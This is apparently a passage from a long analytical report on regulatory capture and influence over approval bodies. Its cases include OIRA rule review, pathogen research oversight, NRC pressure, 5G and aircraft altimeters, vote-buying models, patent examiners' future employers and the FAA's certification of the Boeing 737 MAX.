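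The early collaboration clearly affected who took part and what the advisers read, but it is harder to show that it decided the outcome. The advisers and the internal council were both unfavourable, and the route that succeeded became a serious option only after that. The FDA says it relied on data from three drug programmes, some of which appeared after the advisers met. The congressional staff describe no favour that Biogen gave in return for the approval. Dunn, who had thought that one of the trials might be "a home run", may simply have believed in the drug.

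### Which pathogen experiments reached the reviewers

A case may never reach reviewers because of how a policy defines what must be reviewed. From 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had a framework called P3CO for research that might make a dangerous virus more likely to cause a pandemic. A review group in the department assessed the risks and benefits of such projects and advised the funding agency on whether to pay for them. The funder was usually the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The framework covered only federal funding, so it did not stop anyone from doing the same work with private funds.

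The review group saw only the projects that NIAID sent it. According to Village News (2021), the framework did not require the group to re-examine a project NIAID had decided was outside the definition. NIAID had to refer research that it "reasonably anticipated" would create a pathogen that met the definition, but U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reported that officials had no clear standard for applying those words. NIAID was therefore deciding whether projects it wanted to fund needed the group's review.

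Few of them reached the group. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from the department's preparedness office, lists four projects. NIAID referred two in 2018, one in 2019 and one in 2024. The group accepted the first two with changes and found the risky parts of the other two unacceptable as proposed, and NIAID did not fund those parts. The count alone does not show how many projects the group should have seen, because dangerous proposals may have been rare. Mary Denigan-Macauley of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that without a consistent definition nobody could be sure the group was seeing all of them.

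One project that never reached the group belonged to EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with partners including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 it had a five-year, $3.1 million NIH grant and planned to combine parts of different coronaviruses and infect mice engineered to resemble humans in some respects. The government had paused funding for experiments likely to make SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In May, two NIH officials wrote that the plans appeared to fall under the pause. They asked for more information within 15 days and said they would withhold the next round of money until they received it.

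The Intercept's *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments* (2021) reconstructs what followed from notes that congressional staff took on the emails. EcoHealth's head, Peter Daszak, replied on 8 June that the pause should not apply, because the new viruses differed greatly from the SARS virus that infects people. He also proposed that the researchers would stop at once and tell the agency if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. The officials accepted his argument in July and put a very similar condition into the grant. A committee of NIH scientists had also reviewed the plans and agreed that the pause did not cover them, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*.

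In July 2018 NIAID officials decided that the mouse experiments did not need to go to the P3CO review group either, on condition that EcoHealth notified them as it had promised. By then EcoHealth had already done the experiments, and had continued them after one of its viruses reached a level about 10,000 times that of its parent. NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report this immediately, as the limit required. Daszak answered that he had reported the result in April 2018 and that nobody at the agency had responded. He also argued that the experiment measured copies of the virus's genetic material, not the growth the limit referred to, and that the difference between the viruses had disappeared by the sixth to eighth day. Virologists whom The Intercept consulted rejected these distinctions, but also said that none of the viruses was close enough to the one behind COVID-19 to have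 started the pandemic.

Letting EcoHealth suggest the limit made some sense, since its scientists knew the viruses well. But the limit replaced an outside review, and the people who had negotiated it were also responsible for noticing whether EcoHealth kept to it. The department's inspector general later audited three NIH awards to EcoHealth and found missed opportunities to oversee the research (HHS OIG, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*).

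In 2025 President Trump ordered NIH and other funders to pause or review projects that might involve what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research. On 20 July 2026 the White House science office approved a policy to replace the old system (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). The policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, such as those that make a pathogen spread more easily. Universities must check all their federally funded life sciences research against the policy's definition. Borderline projects need an opinion from an independent body that serves the whole government (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). The policy is due to take effect in mid-November 2026 (Infection Control Today, *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function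 Policy*, 2026).

Funders will therefore no longer have sole control over referrals, and the decision about what to refer now starts with researchers and their universities. They want the funding, but they also risk losing federal funding for up to five years if they break the rules, which may lead them to refer harmless work or abandon it. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the wording could prove too loose or too strict. The article also reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

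### Places in a faster queue

An agency can also favour an applicant by deciding its case sooner. The FDA aims to finish reviewing priority drugs four months sooner than most others, so a firm that loses $10 million a month while it waits would accept any condition costing less than $40 million in exchange for priority review. Officials who grant priority can ask for the same concessions as officials who threaten delay, but the request looks much friendlier because the firm ends up better off than under the normal timetable.

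The FDA uses a medical test to decide which drugs get priority review, so a firm that wants the faster review has to argue from its evidence, and its rivals know what they would have to argue too. If the test were whether a product served the national interest, the firm could offer a lower price or a new factory instead. That might benefit the public, but it wouldn't show whether the drug was safe. Since 2025 the FDA has also been able to award national priority vouchers, which gives any firm that wants one a reason to find out privately what the officials choosing the recipients would value.

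If the choice is unfair, rivals have little recourse because nobody has refused their applications, even if reviewers set those applications aside to finish the favoured one.

### When advice becomes a deal

The best argument for early meetings is that they prevent waste. Suppose a trial costs $100 million and a firm working alone has a 30% chance of measuring an outcome that the agency will not accept. A meeting that reduces the chance to 10% saves $20 million on average. It also spares patients a useless trial and reviewers a hopeless application. The FDA's guidance encourages such contact for similar reasons.

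Privacy can also help. Yackee points out that officials need technical information that perhaps only the regulated firms have, and that having to publish every conversation could make people less willing to supply it. She cites work on government budgets which suggests that secrecy is easier to justify while people are still exploring options than when they are close to a decision. That argument works better for rules, where the public usually gets a chance to comment later, than for a product whose application may stay confidential until the agency approves it.

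An official gives advice when she explains what evidence the law requires, would tell a rival firm the same thing, and can still recommend refusal after seeing the results. She makes a deal when she promises a favourable step in return for something. For example, the Authority's staff are giving advice if they tell Tarn to test its potato on clay, but they are making a deal if they say one season of trials will be enough as long as Tarn pays for a laboratory at the port, because the laboratory provides no evidence about the potato.

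Some cases fall in between. Tarn might offer to leave a wider strip of bare land around its fields if the staff drop their request for a second season of trials. A wide enough strip could make the second season unnecessary if its purpose was to measure how far the pollen travels. But if the staff wanted to learn whether the potato harms insects that feed on it, the strip doesn't help, and Tarn has avoided a test by offering something unrelated. An outsider can tell which happened only if the staff recorded why they wanted the second season and what Tarn offered instead. Someone who took no part in the talks should then judge whether the exchange makes sense, since the staff who agreed to it will find it awkward to change their minds.

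## Consent from offices outside the approval body

The Plant Authority's staff can settle many matters with Tarn Seeds in private, but the deputy trade minister takes no part in those talks. If the director withholds approval of the potato until she agrees, he does so because she or her colleagues control something else he needs.

### How an outside office gets its hold

That something is often money. Suppose the government will soon decide whether to pay for an $8 million laboratory, and the director believes that listing the potato would lower his chance of getting it from 80% to 70%. Leaving the potato off the agenda is worth $800,000 to the Authority on average. The minister needn't mention the laboratory, and she may not know the director is thinking about it.

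A government that appoints an approval body's director has similar influence over that body, especially if it can dismiss the director at will. For example, CAISI, the centre that tests frontier AI models, is part of the US Commerce Department, so anyone the White House contacts there has superiors whom the president can dismiss.

An outside office may also control publication. Staff who need its clearance to release a document can't announce a finding on their own, however sure they are. The White House allegedly held up the FDA's salmon assessment in this way.

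A security agency can delay an approval without any of these powers if the director fears a public dispute with it. Suppose its officials warn him that the sensors in Tarn's trial fields could send data abroad, but say their evidence is secret. He can't check the warning, and he would take the blame if he ignored it and it proved right. So he may wait until they are satisfied, although the statute gives them no part in the decision.

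### OIRA and its 90 days

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the US president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews other agencies' draft rules. It has no say over individual products, but a rule can determine which tests a product must pass, so a delayed rule can hold up every application that depends on it.

President Reagan introduced this review in 1981, and President Clinton revised it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866. Agencies must send OIRA every "significant" rule, including those with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million and those that raise legal or policy issues for the president's priorities. OIRA makes the final decision on which rules qualify.

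Statutes usually assign the decision to someone other than the outside office whose consent is needed. *Who Will Run the EPA* notes that most US environmental statutes put the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge, but argues that under President Obama the EPA head in practice answered to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, note that OMB has no formal power to make an agency change a rule. But agencies are thought to routinely comply with the changes OMB wants, because it can stall a rule indefinitely.

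OIRA has 90 days to finish a review. The order lets OMB's director extend the review once by up to 30 days "and" lets the agency head request an extension, as quoted in *Improving the Timeliness of OIRA Regulatory Review* (2013), a statement by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure. OIRA apparently takes this to mean that agencies can request unlimited extra time, and it often asks them to, according to The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013). *CPR Scholars*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, reads the same words as allowing 120 days at most.

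The order also lets an agency publish its rule once the review period ends, unless OIRA has returned the draft for more work. Yet in the first half of 2013 OIRA completed 63 reviews that had taken more than six months, and 27 of those had taken more than a year. The agencies had either asked for extensions or chosen not to publish without OIRA's consent.

The average review took about 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. ACUS warned against reading too much into the last figure, because a review enters the average only when it ends, and OIRA was then clearing its oldest cases. Unfinished reviews more than a year old fell from 51 in mid-May 2013 to 27 in mid-September. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026) put the typical review at about two and a half months, which is within the limit.

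### Waiting for permission to submit

The 90 days for OIRA's review begin only when an agency formally submits its draft. *Length of Rule Reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (Copeland 2013), a report to the Administrative Conference, includes anonymous accounts of the period before submission from senior employees of 11 departments and agencies. Some said they needed OIRA's permission to submit a rule at all, and that OIRA sometimes gave it only if they first made every change it wanted. According to *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*, a summary of the report by the advocacy group Center for Effective Government, the wait for permission commonly lasted months and in one case more than a year. Even rules with deadlines set by statute or court order were delayed.

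Suppose an agency finishes a draft in January, OIRA spends ten months asking for changes, and the agency submits the revised draft in November. If OIRA clears it the next day, the official record shows a one-day review. Copeland found important rules that OIRA had approved within a day or two of receiving them. He also found some evidence that OIRA logged rules as received later than agencies had sent them.

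The people he interviewed had reason to blame OIRA for their own agencies' delays, and their anonymity makes their stories hard to check. The one-day approvals are better evidence, since nobody can read a complicated rule and its economic analysis that fast without having seen them before. By 2003, OIRA had also told GAO, Congress's auditor, that its influence could be greatest during informal review, but it maintained that agencies had to document only changes made after formal submission. At a later U.S. House hearing, a member recalled asking OIRA's administrator for a list of rules under informal review and being told that the administrator did not know what he meant.

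In December 2013 the Washington Post reported that the White House had delayed rules that might cause trouble in the 2012 election. Officials had told some agencies to hold off submitting proposals for up to a year, according to the version of the story in The Japan Times, *White House delayed rules before election* (2013). The rules covered subjects such as industrial boilers, health insurance and workers' exposure to silica dust, which damages the lungs. The administration replied that it reviewed rules much as its predecessors had, but several former officials told the Post that the delays were longer and clearly political, according to CBS News' *W.H. delayed Obamacare, EPA rules till after 2012 election*.

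The published reports rely mainly on interviews, but several officials gave similar accounts to the Post and to Copeland. An instruction not to submit a rule also comes close to an informal veto, since no law gives White House aides the power to refuse a rule.

### Whether lobbying OIRA changes rules

The US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) meets with anyone who asks to discuss a rule under review. Since 1993 it has had to log these meetings, so researchers can see who attended.

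Haeder and Yackee looked at 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Outside groups had lobbied on 126 of them, or about 8%. After dropping rules with missing data, they used plagiarism-detection software to compare each agency's submitted draft with the published text. The median lobbied rule changed by 11%, and the most altered one by 86%. Because groups don't choose their targets at random, Haeder and Yackee used one statistical model to estimate which rules attracted lobbying and a second to estimate how much those rules changed.

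Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, or about 12 points for twenty groups. Each professional lobbying firm was associated with about two points more, and each meeting attended only by industry groups with 2.3 points more.

One rule in the sample ended an exemption for asthma inhalers that used ozone-depleting gases. A group asked OIRA in writing for more time for one widely used inhaler, and the final rule allowed an extra year. No public interest group had lobbied on the rule. Groups other than businesses also did well. After the union for Social Security judges met OIRA, a draft rule no longer set a minimum number of cases per judge, and a mandatory scheduling programme became a three-year pilot.

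Meetings attended only by public interest groups had no statistically significant link with change. The estimate for them, about five points per meeting, was larger than industry's but very imprecise, perhaps because there were too few such meetings to measure the link well. The result therefore doesn't show that OIRA ignores these groups. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* counted 65% of participants in OIRA meetings as representing industry and 12% as representing public interest groups.

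Haeder and Yackee warn that their results may not be causal. A rule with obvious defects might attract lobbyists and also need rewriting with or without them. Their measure also doesn't show whether a change made a rule stricter or weaker, although weighting the changes by importance gave similar results. They could compare only the last draft with the final text, so they missed any changes lobbyists won during informal review. For each earlier formal review by OIRA, a rule changed three or four points less in the final review. That would make sense if much of the bargaining had already happened.

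### Coordination and its critics

Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from September 2009 to August 2012, argues in *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013) that outsiders misunderstand the office. In his account, OIRA mostly gathers what other parts of the government know. The Department of Agriculture can explain how an EPA rule would affect farmers, and trade officials can spot a conflict with a treaty. When a review drags on, it is usually because another department has raised a serious concern that nobody has resolved. Many of these concerns are technical, and career officials handle them. He thinks a delay is often worthwhile because a final rule with a legal mistake causes more trouble than a late one, and even a proposed rule can change how firms behave.

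Sunstein knew the process from the inside, but he was also defending his own record, and he calls his account impressionistic. He was in office for most of the run-up to the 2012 election. ACUS gives him some support, since it found that delays had several causes, including fewer staff, more complicated rules and slower replies from other departments. It also reports that agency employees cited election-year worries as a reason.

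Critics object mainly to how little of OIRA's review the public can see. *A Place for Agency Expertise* argues that OIRA suggests dozens of intricate changes to some rules, including to the agency's technical explanations, and almost never gives evidence for them. The Center for Effective Government complains that a small office of economists and lawyers can revise standards that specialists have worked on for years. ProPublica describes how FedEx, UPS and other air-freight companies lobbied OIRA over a rule on rest for pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration exempted cargo pilots from the rule it issued in December 2011. It cited the cost of covering them, and an outsider can't tell how much the lobbying mattered.

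Sunstein's defence and the critics' complaint can both be right. If OIRA circulates a draft to ten departments and waits until each agrees, it will catch mistakes but also give ten departments a way to stop the rule without refusing on the record. A lobbyist who fails to persuade the agency can try any of them. The case for coordination is weakest for the rules held back before the 2012 election, because other departments can't correct errors in a draft that the agency isn't allowed to submit.

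### Independent agencies since February 2025

Congress made some US regulators independent agencies, run by members with fixed terms, partly to limit the president's influence over them. These agencies include the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio spectrum, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. Executive Order 12866 had exempted independent agencies' rules from OIRA review.

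President Trump ended that exemption on 18 February 2025 with Executive Order 14215. Independent agencies must now send OIRA their significant rules before publishing them. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its regulation of banks. It also tells OMB's director to set performance standards for the heads of independent agencies, and to adjust the agencies' spending if it doesn't fit the president's priorities. Each agency must have a White House liaison, and its staff may not advance a reading of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's.

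On 22 May 2025 OIRA completed its first review of an FCC rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Chapter 6* counts 449 OIRA reviews in 2025, down from 554 in 2024, despite the office's wider remit.

The order's supporters argue that voters elect a president to run the executive branch and can't hold anyone to account for agencies he doesn't control. Opponents reply that Congress wanted some decisions, such as whether a reactor is safe, made by people who don't have to win elections. OIRA still reviews rules, not licences, so the order gives it no formal say over a particular reactor. The provisions on money and performance aren't limited to rules, because a commission that depends on OMB for both has a reason to consider what the White House wants in any decision.

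### Pressure on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which applies only to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It tells the commission to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within 12 months on an application to keep an existing one running. To enforce the deadlines, the order calls for a cap on the hourly fees the NRC may recover from applicants, which is meant to make the agency lose money when its reviews run late. The order also requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final versions due by late November 2026. Under Executive Order 14215, the NRC must submit the significant regulations to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review.

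Another provision gives other departments a large part of the safety decision. If the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has tested a reactor design and found that it works safely, the NRC is to look only at new risks from civilian use. The NRC still grants the licence, but a company that can satisfy the Department of Energy, which has a mission to promote nuclear power, will have much less left to prove to the NRC.

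Three weeks after signing the order, the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair. By statute, a president may remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said the president dismissed him without cause. In September 2025 another commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told a Senate committee that the administration could fire him on any given day.

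E&E News, which covers energy policy, reported in July 2025 that the staff had come under pressure too. It cited three anonymous sources who knew about a meeting in May. There, a representative of DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, told the chair and senior staff to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the two departments had tested. The remark may have been a crude summary of the published order. Taken literally, though, it went further than the order, which still lets staff refuse a design over new risks.

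Faster decisions alone are not evidence of pressure. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application and well ahead of the original schedule. But the staff had begun the review before either of the president's orders, and most of it took place after July 2024, when Congress told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act to work more efficiently. Better evidence would be a written safety objection that staff dropped after a call from outside, with no new analysis to explain the change.

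### 5G networks and aircraft altimeters

In the dispute over 5G and aircraft, the approval body, the FCC, had already voted in February 2020 to open the 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz part of the C-band radio spectrum to mobile networks. The auction that followed raised about $81 billion. About $69 billion of that came from Verizon and AT&T, which planned to switch on their new transmitters on 5 December 2021.

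Radio altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height above the ground, use frequencies from 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz. In October 2020 the aviation standards body RTCA warned that strong signals from 5G masts could cause false readings, because some altimeters pick up signals from outside their own band. The FCC considered the gap between the 5G and altimeter bands wide enough. That December the FAA and the Department of Transportation asked for the FCC's auction of the 5G frequencies to be postponed. They sent the request to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which represents federal agencies on spectrum matters, but that agency did not forward it to the FCC.

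The FAA could restrict flights, although it could not revoke a spectrum licence. On 2 November 2021 it published a warning about altimeters. Two days later the companies postponed their 5G launch to 5 January, and later that month they offered to run at lower power for six months. On 7 December the FAA issued orders that would bar some aircraft from landing in poor visibility near 5G transmitters. The companies' chief executives rejected a further delay on 2 January, then agreed the next day to wait until 19 January.

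As that date approached, airline executives warned that more than 1,100 flights a day could be cancelled, diverted or delayed. On 18 January the companies agreed to leave transmitters near some airports off temporarily. They launched their networks elsewhere the next day, 45 days late. At an interest rate of 5% a year, holding $69 billion of unused licences for that long costs about $425 million. But stranding passengers would have been a far worse start for the networks, and the FAA could have blamed the companies for it.

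Both sides had some evidence. Mobile companies pointed out that about 40 countries already used similar frequencies without a proven case of interference. Some of those countries used lower power or kept transmitters further from runways, so their experience did not establish what would happen in the United States. The first American transmitters stayed below 3.8 gigahertz, at least 400 megahertz below the frequencies that altimeters use.

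The delay gave the FAA time to test altimeters model by model, using data on the location and power of transmitters. By 20 January it had cleared about 78% of the US commercial fleet to land in poor visibility at airports near 5G. It could have done much of that work in 2020 if the agencies had shared their data then, which supports Sunstein's case for coordination.

Airlines fitted filters or new altimeters to the remaining aircraft by mid-2023, while wireless companies kept some limits on 5G near airports. By early that year the FAA had received more than 420 reports of altimeter trouble near 5G transmitters. It could not rule out interference in about 100 of them, but nobody had traced an accident to 5G.

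## Influence on the members and staff who decide

An outsider who fails to influence the Plant Authority's director can still try the board members who vote and the staff who examine the file. Under majority voting, a board can be much easier to sway than a single official, even though several people have to change their minds.

### The price of a majority

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows how an outsider could get a committee to pass a measure that all its members dislike while paying them almost nothing. For example, a seven-member board might need four votes to pass a measure that would impose a loss of 10 on each member, so without outside influence they would all vote no. Before the vote, the outsider privately promises each member 11 for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive and 0.01 for any other yes vote. A member's yes vote is decisive, and the member is called pivotal, if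 exactly three of the other six members also vote yes, because the measure then passes only with that member's vote.

A member who is wondering how to vote faces these results:

| Yes votes among the other six | If he votes no | If he votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 (the measure fails either way) | 0 | 0.01 |
| 3 (his vote decides) | 0 | 11 − 10 = 1 |
| 4, 5 or 6 (the measure passes either way) | −10 | 0.01 − 10 = −9.99 |

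Voting yes is better for a member in every row, so he doesn't need to guess what the others will do. All seven members reason the same way and vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the outsider owes each member only 0.01, or 0.07 in total. Together, the members have lost 70. If one official with the same dislike of the measure had decided alone, the outsider would have had to pay more than 10, because a lone official's vote is always decisive.

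Agreeing beforehand to vote no doesn't protect the seven members, because each can break the agreement and collect 0.01 without changing the result. They would need a binding contract that fined anyone who voted yes. In an earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó (2004) suggests that disciplined political parties partly serve this purpose in legislatures.

The outsider would need to make only five offers, since a measure with five votes still passes if one member changes sides, and the cost would fall to 0.05. If two of the seven members are honest, refusing every offer and voting no, the other five still pass the measure for 0.05. If three are honest, the remaining four votes are all decisive and the outsider has to pay 44.

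The scheme depends on strong assumptions. The outsider must see how each member voted, or she couldn't tell a decisive yes from a superfluous one. The members must also believe her promises, so she needs to look rich enough to pay the 44 she would owe if the measure passed by a single vote. Dal Bó has in mind a large company that deals with many legislatures over time and wants a reputation for paying what it promised. He also starts with a single outsider. A rival offering members money to vote no would raise the price, although even a small cost of joining the contest might keep the rival away.

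Finally, the members must care about the result and the money but not about the act of voting yes. If each member needed 2 to make up for the guilt of voting yes, or for the trouble it caused him with whoever appointed him, the outsider would have to add 2 to every offer, and five members would cost her about 10.

A secret ballot prevents this scheme because the outsider can see only whether the measure passed. She can still promise four members 10.01 each if it passes. All four then slightly prefer that it pass, so they vote yes and she pays 40.04. By Dal Bó's reasoning, she can't rely on winning for less than 40. The price is the same if she can see the votes but can only offer a fixed sum for a yes vote, whether or not that vote is decisive. However, secrecy also makes it harder for the public to hold members to account.

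Promises this precise would be hard to make discreetly, so the model is more useful as a warning than as a description of real boards. The warning is that a member who thinks the result is already settled will give up his vote for little. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* applies similar reasoning to the union leader Jimmy Hoffa. It infers from a witness's testimony that Hoffa tried to convince jurors he had already bought the jury. Paying more people than necessary can save money, because each of them then expects his vote to matter less.

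Dal Bó also offers his result as one explanation for why lobbying looks so profitable. He cites US data in which some interest groups received benefits worth about 10,000 times what they spent on politics. This is weak support for his model because the groups might have received much of the benefit without spending anything.

### Blocking under consensus

If all seven members must agree, every yes vote is decisive, so the cheap scheme no longer works. The outsider must then compensate everyone, which costs just over 70. Dal Bó shows that members could protect themselves from costless manipulation by keeping the right to switch to unanimity in a secret vote. He adds that if any one member could force the switch, each would in effect have a veto, and a real committee would get little done.

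The same rule makes a good measure cheap to stop. Suppose now that the members favour a measure and each would gain 10 from it. Under unanimity, an opponent needs only one of them:

| What the outsider wants | Majority, decisive votes rewarded | Majority, secret ballot | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pass a measure that costs each member 10 | 0.07 | just over 40 | just over 70 |
| To block a measure that gives each member 10 | 0.07 | just over 40 | just over 10 |

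The opponent can also look for the member who cares least about the measure. If one of the seven would gain only 2 from it, a bribe of slightly more than 2 is enough to block it. Requiring consensus therefore protects a board deciding on Tarn's potato well against a bribe from Tarn, but poorly against one from a rival seed firm.

A single objector can sometimes block a decision without any money being involved. The World Trade Organization appoints the members of its Appellate Body by consensus, so one government can block an appointment. The United States did so from 2017, and by December 2019 the body had too few members left to hear new appeals. The US veto was formal, because the consensus rule gives every government the same power. An informal veto arises when a board can legally decide by majority but habitually waits until nobody objects. A member who asks for more time can then delay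 a decision even if he would lose the vote.

### Informal control in the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble. Its members hold votes roughly in proportion to their economic weight. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, enough to block the few decisions that need 85%, such as amending the IMF's founding agreement. An ordinary loan needs only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States has no formal veto over it.

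The political scientist Randall Stone argued in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that the US government can nevertheless control such loans when it cares enough. The Fund's executive board of about two dozen directors seldom votes. Instead, its chair normally judges whether a proposal has enough support. By that time, the staff have negotiated the terms with the borrowing government, and the directors approve or reject the package without rewriting it. While the staff and managers are still working on the terms, US officials have better access to them than most, and can therefore influence the people who draft the proposal. Those drafters have the same advantage over the directors that the staff who drafted Tarn's licence had over the board.

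In Stone's account, weaker countries tolerate this as part of a bargain. The Fund follows its formal rules most of the time, and those rules give weaker countries more say than they would have in direct dealings with Washington. In return, these countries let the United States take control informally when a country important to it is in crisis. The US government has reason to use this privilege sparingly, because other members would stop supporting the Fund if it never followed its rules.

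Stone had tested part of this argument in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), on IMF programmes from 1992 to 2002. Countries important to the United States received loans with less extensive conditions, but only if they were vulnerable enough to call on American help. In ordinary cases, the staff seemed to have wide discretion, which fits his claim that American control is temporary. But the staff may have their own reasons to ask less of such countries, for example if a collapse would spread to their neighbours. Statistics on loan conditions can't fully separate these reasons from American pressure.

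The influence Stone describes often gets a loan approved or softens its terms, much as the deputy trade minister used her influence to stop the reviewers' refusal from reaching the board. Deciding by consensus also gives the Fund's directors unequal power, because everyone knows roughly how a formal vote would go. A director who represents a group of small countries can object, but the others could outvote him, and he may want their support for a later loan.

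### Patent examiners and their future employers

Many approvals depend more on one staff member's judgement than on a board's vote. At the US Patent and Trademark Office, an examiner decides whether each application deserves a patent. A patent only lets an inventor stop others from using the invention and does not give permission to sell a product. But the examiner's job is similar to that of a reviewer at an approval body, and researchers can use the office's data to follow individual decisions.

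Many patent examiners later join the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) reports that an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year in 2024, while a newly hired patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. The cover sheet of their correspondence names both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' decisions, but they are busy and have a reason to keep output high, so they rarely look closely.

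Tabakovic and Wollmann collected just over a million patent applications decided between 2001 and 2015. They linked each one to its examiner and used lists of licensed patent practitioners to find which examiners had moved to which firms. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within narrow technical units, so examiners couldn't choose the easiest files from a firm they liked. In their strictest comparison, they tested whether an examiner treated his future employer better than he treated other firms, after allowing for how that employer usually fared with other examiners.

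Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. In the strictest comparison, this amounted to eight or nine extra grants for every 100 applications. Grant rates were also 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal area as the eventual employer. Because people care about where they work, these were firms the examiners might also have joined.

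A firm's good applications might have led an examiner both to grant it more patents and to want to work there. Two further tests make this less likely to explain the whole result. The advantage for future employers averaged about 7 percentage points in years when private hiring was weak and 16 points when it was strong. Examiners who later left for private practice also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, and they had chosen those universities before they saw any applications. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such preference.

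The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, and citations are a common though rough measure of quality. Examination usually adds about 65 words to the shortest independent claim in a patent, which narrows what the inventor controls. When the applicant was a future employer, examiners added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words, although errors in the data on claims make this result less reliable than the others.

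None of this proves that anyone made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that an examiner may simply avoid annoying people he will soon ask for a job. Firms may also offer jobs to examiners who have been easy to deal with, which could explain part of the pattern. In that case, leniency would improve an examiner's chances of a job even if he had never thought about leaving. The paper was still a working paper when they revised it in July 2024, but it compares the same person's decisions on different firms, which is stronger evidence than a count of officials who change jobs.

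Studies of other agencies have found different results. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research on bank examiners that tended not to find capture, and a study of the Securities and Exchange Commission in which law firms defending the agency's targets hired its harsher prosecutors. Officials who hope for a private job may want to show that they are tough and capable, because clients will pay for someone who knows what a demanding regulator looks for. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) also reports that findings vary by agency.

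The patent data also partly support this kinder view. Overall, patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. A ban on joining law firms might therefore deprive the office of some of its better examiners, and Tabakovic and Wollmann decline to recommend one on their evidence.

### How the FAA came to depend on Boeing

An applicant that knows much more than the staff do can influence them without offering them anything. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it delegates much of the checking to engineers who act on its behalf while employed by the manufacturer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what happened when the FAA relied on Boeing's engineers to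 help certify the 737 MAX, two of which later crashed.

Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software known as MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing also wanted to sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training.

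In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to present MCAS to regulators. They feared that calling it a new function would lead to "a greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it as an addition to the existing system for adjusting the aircraft's trim. An authorized representative agreed to the plan. The committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA about the discussion.

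The FAA also lacked important test results. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond to such a condition within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four authorized representatives who knew about the test told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

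Some representatives noticed the danger. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing didn't address these concerns properly, and the representative didn't pass them on to the FAA. The aircraft went into service with MCAS relying on one sensor at a time.

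In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's stabilizer at low speed. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

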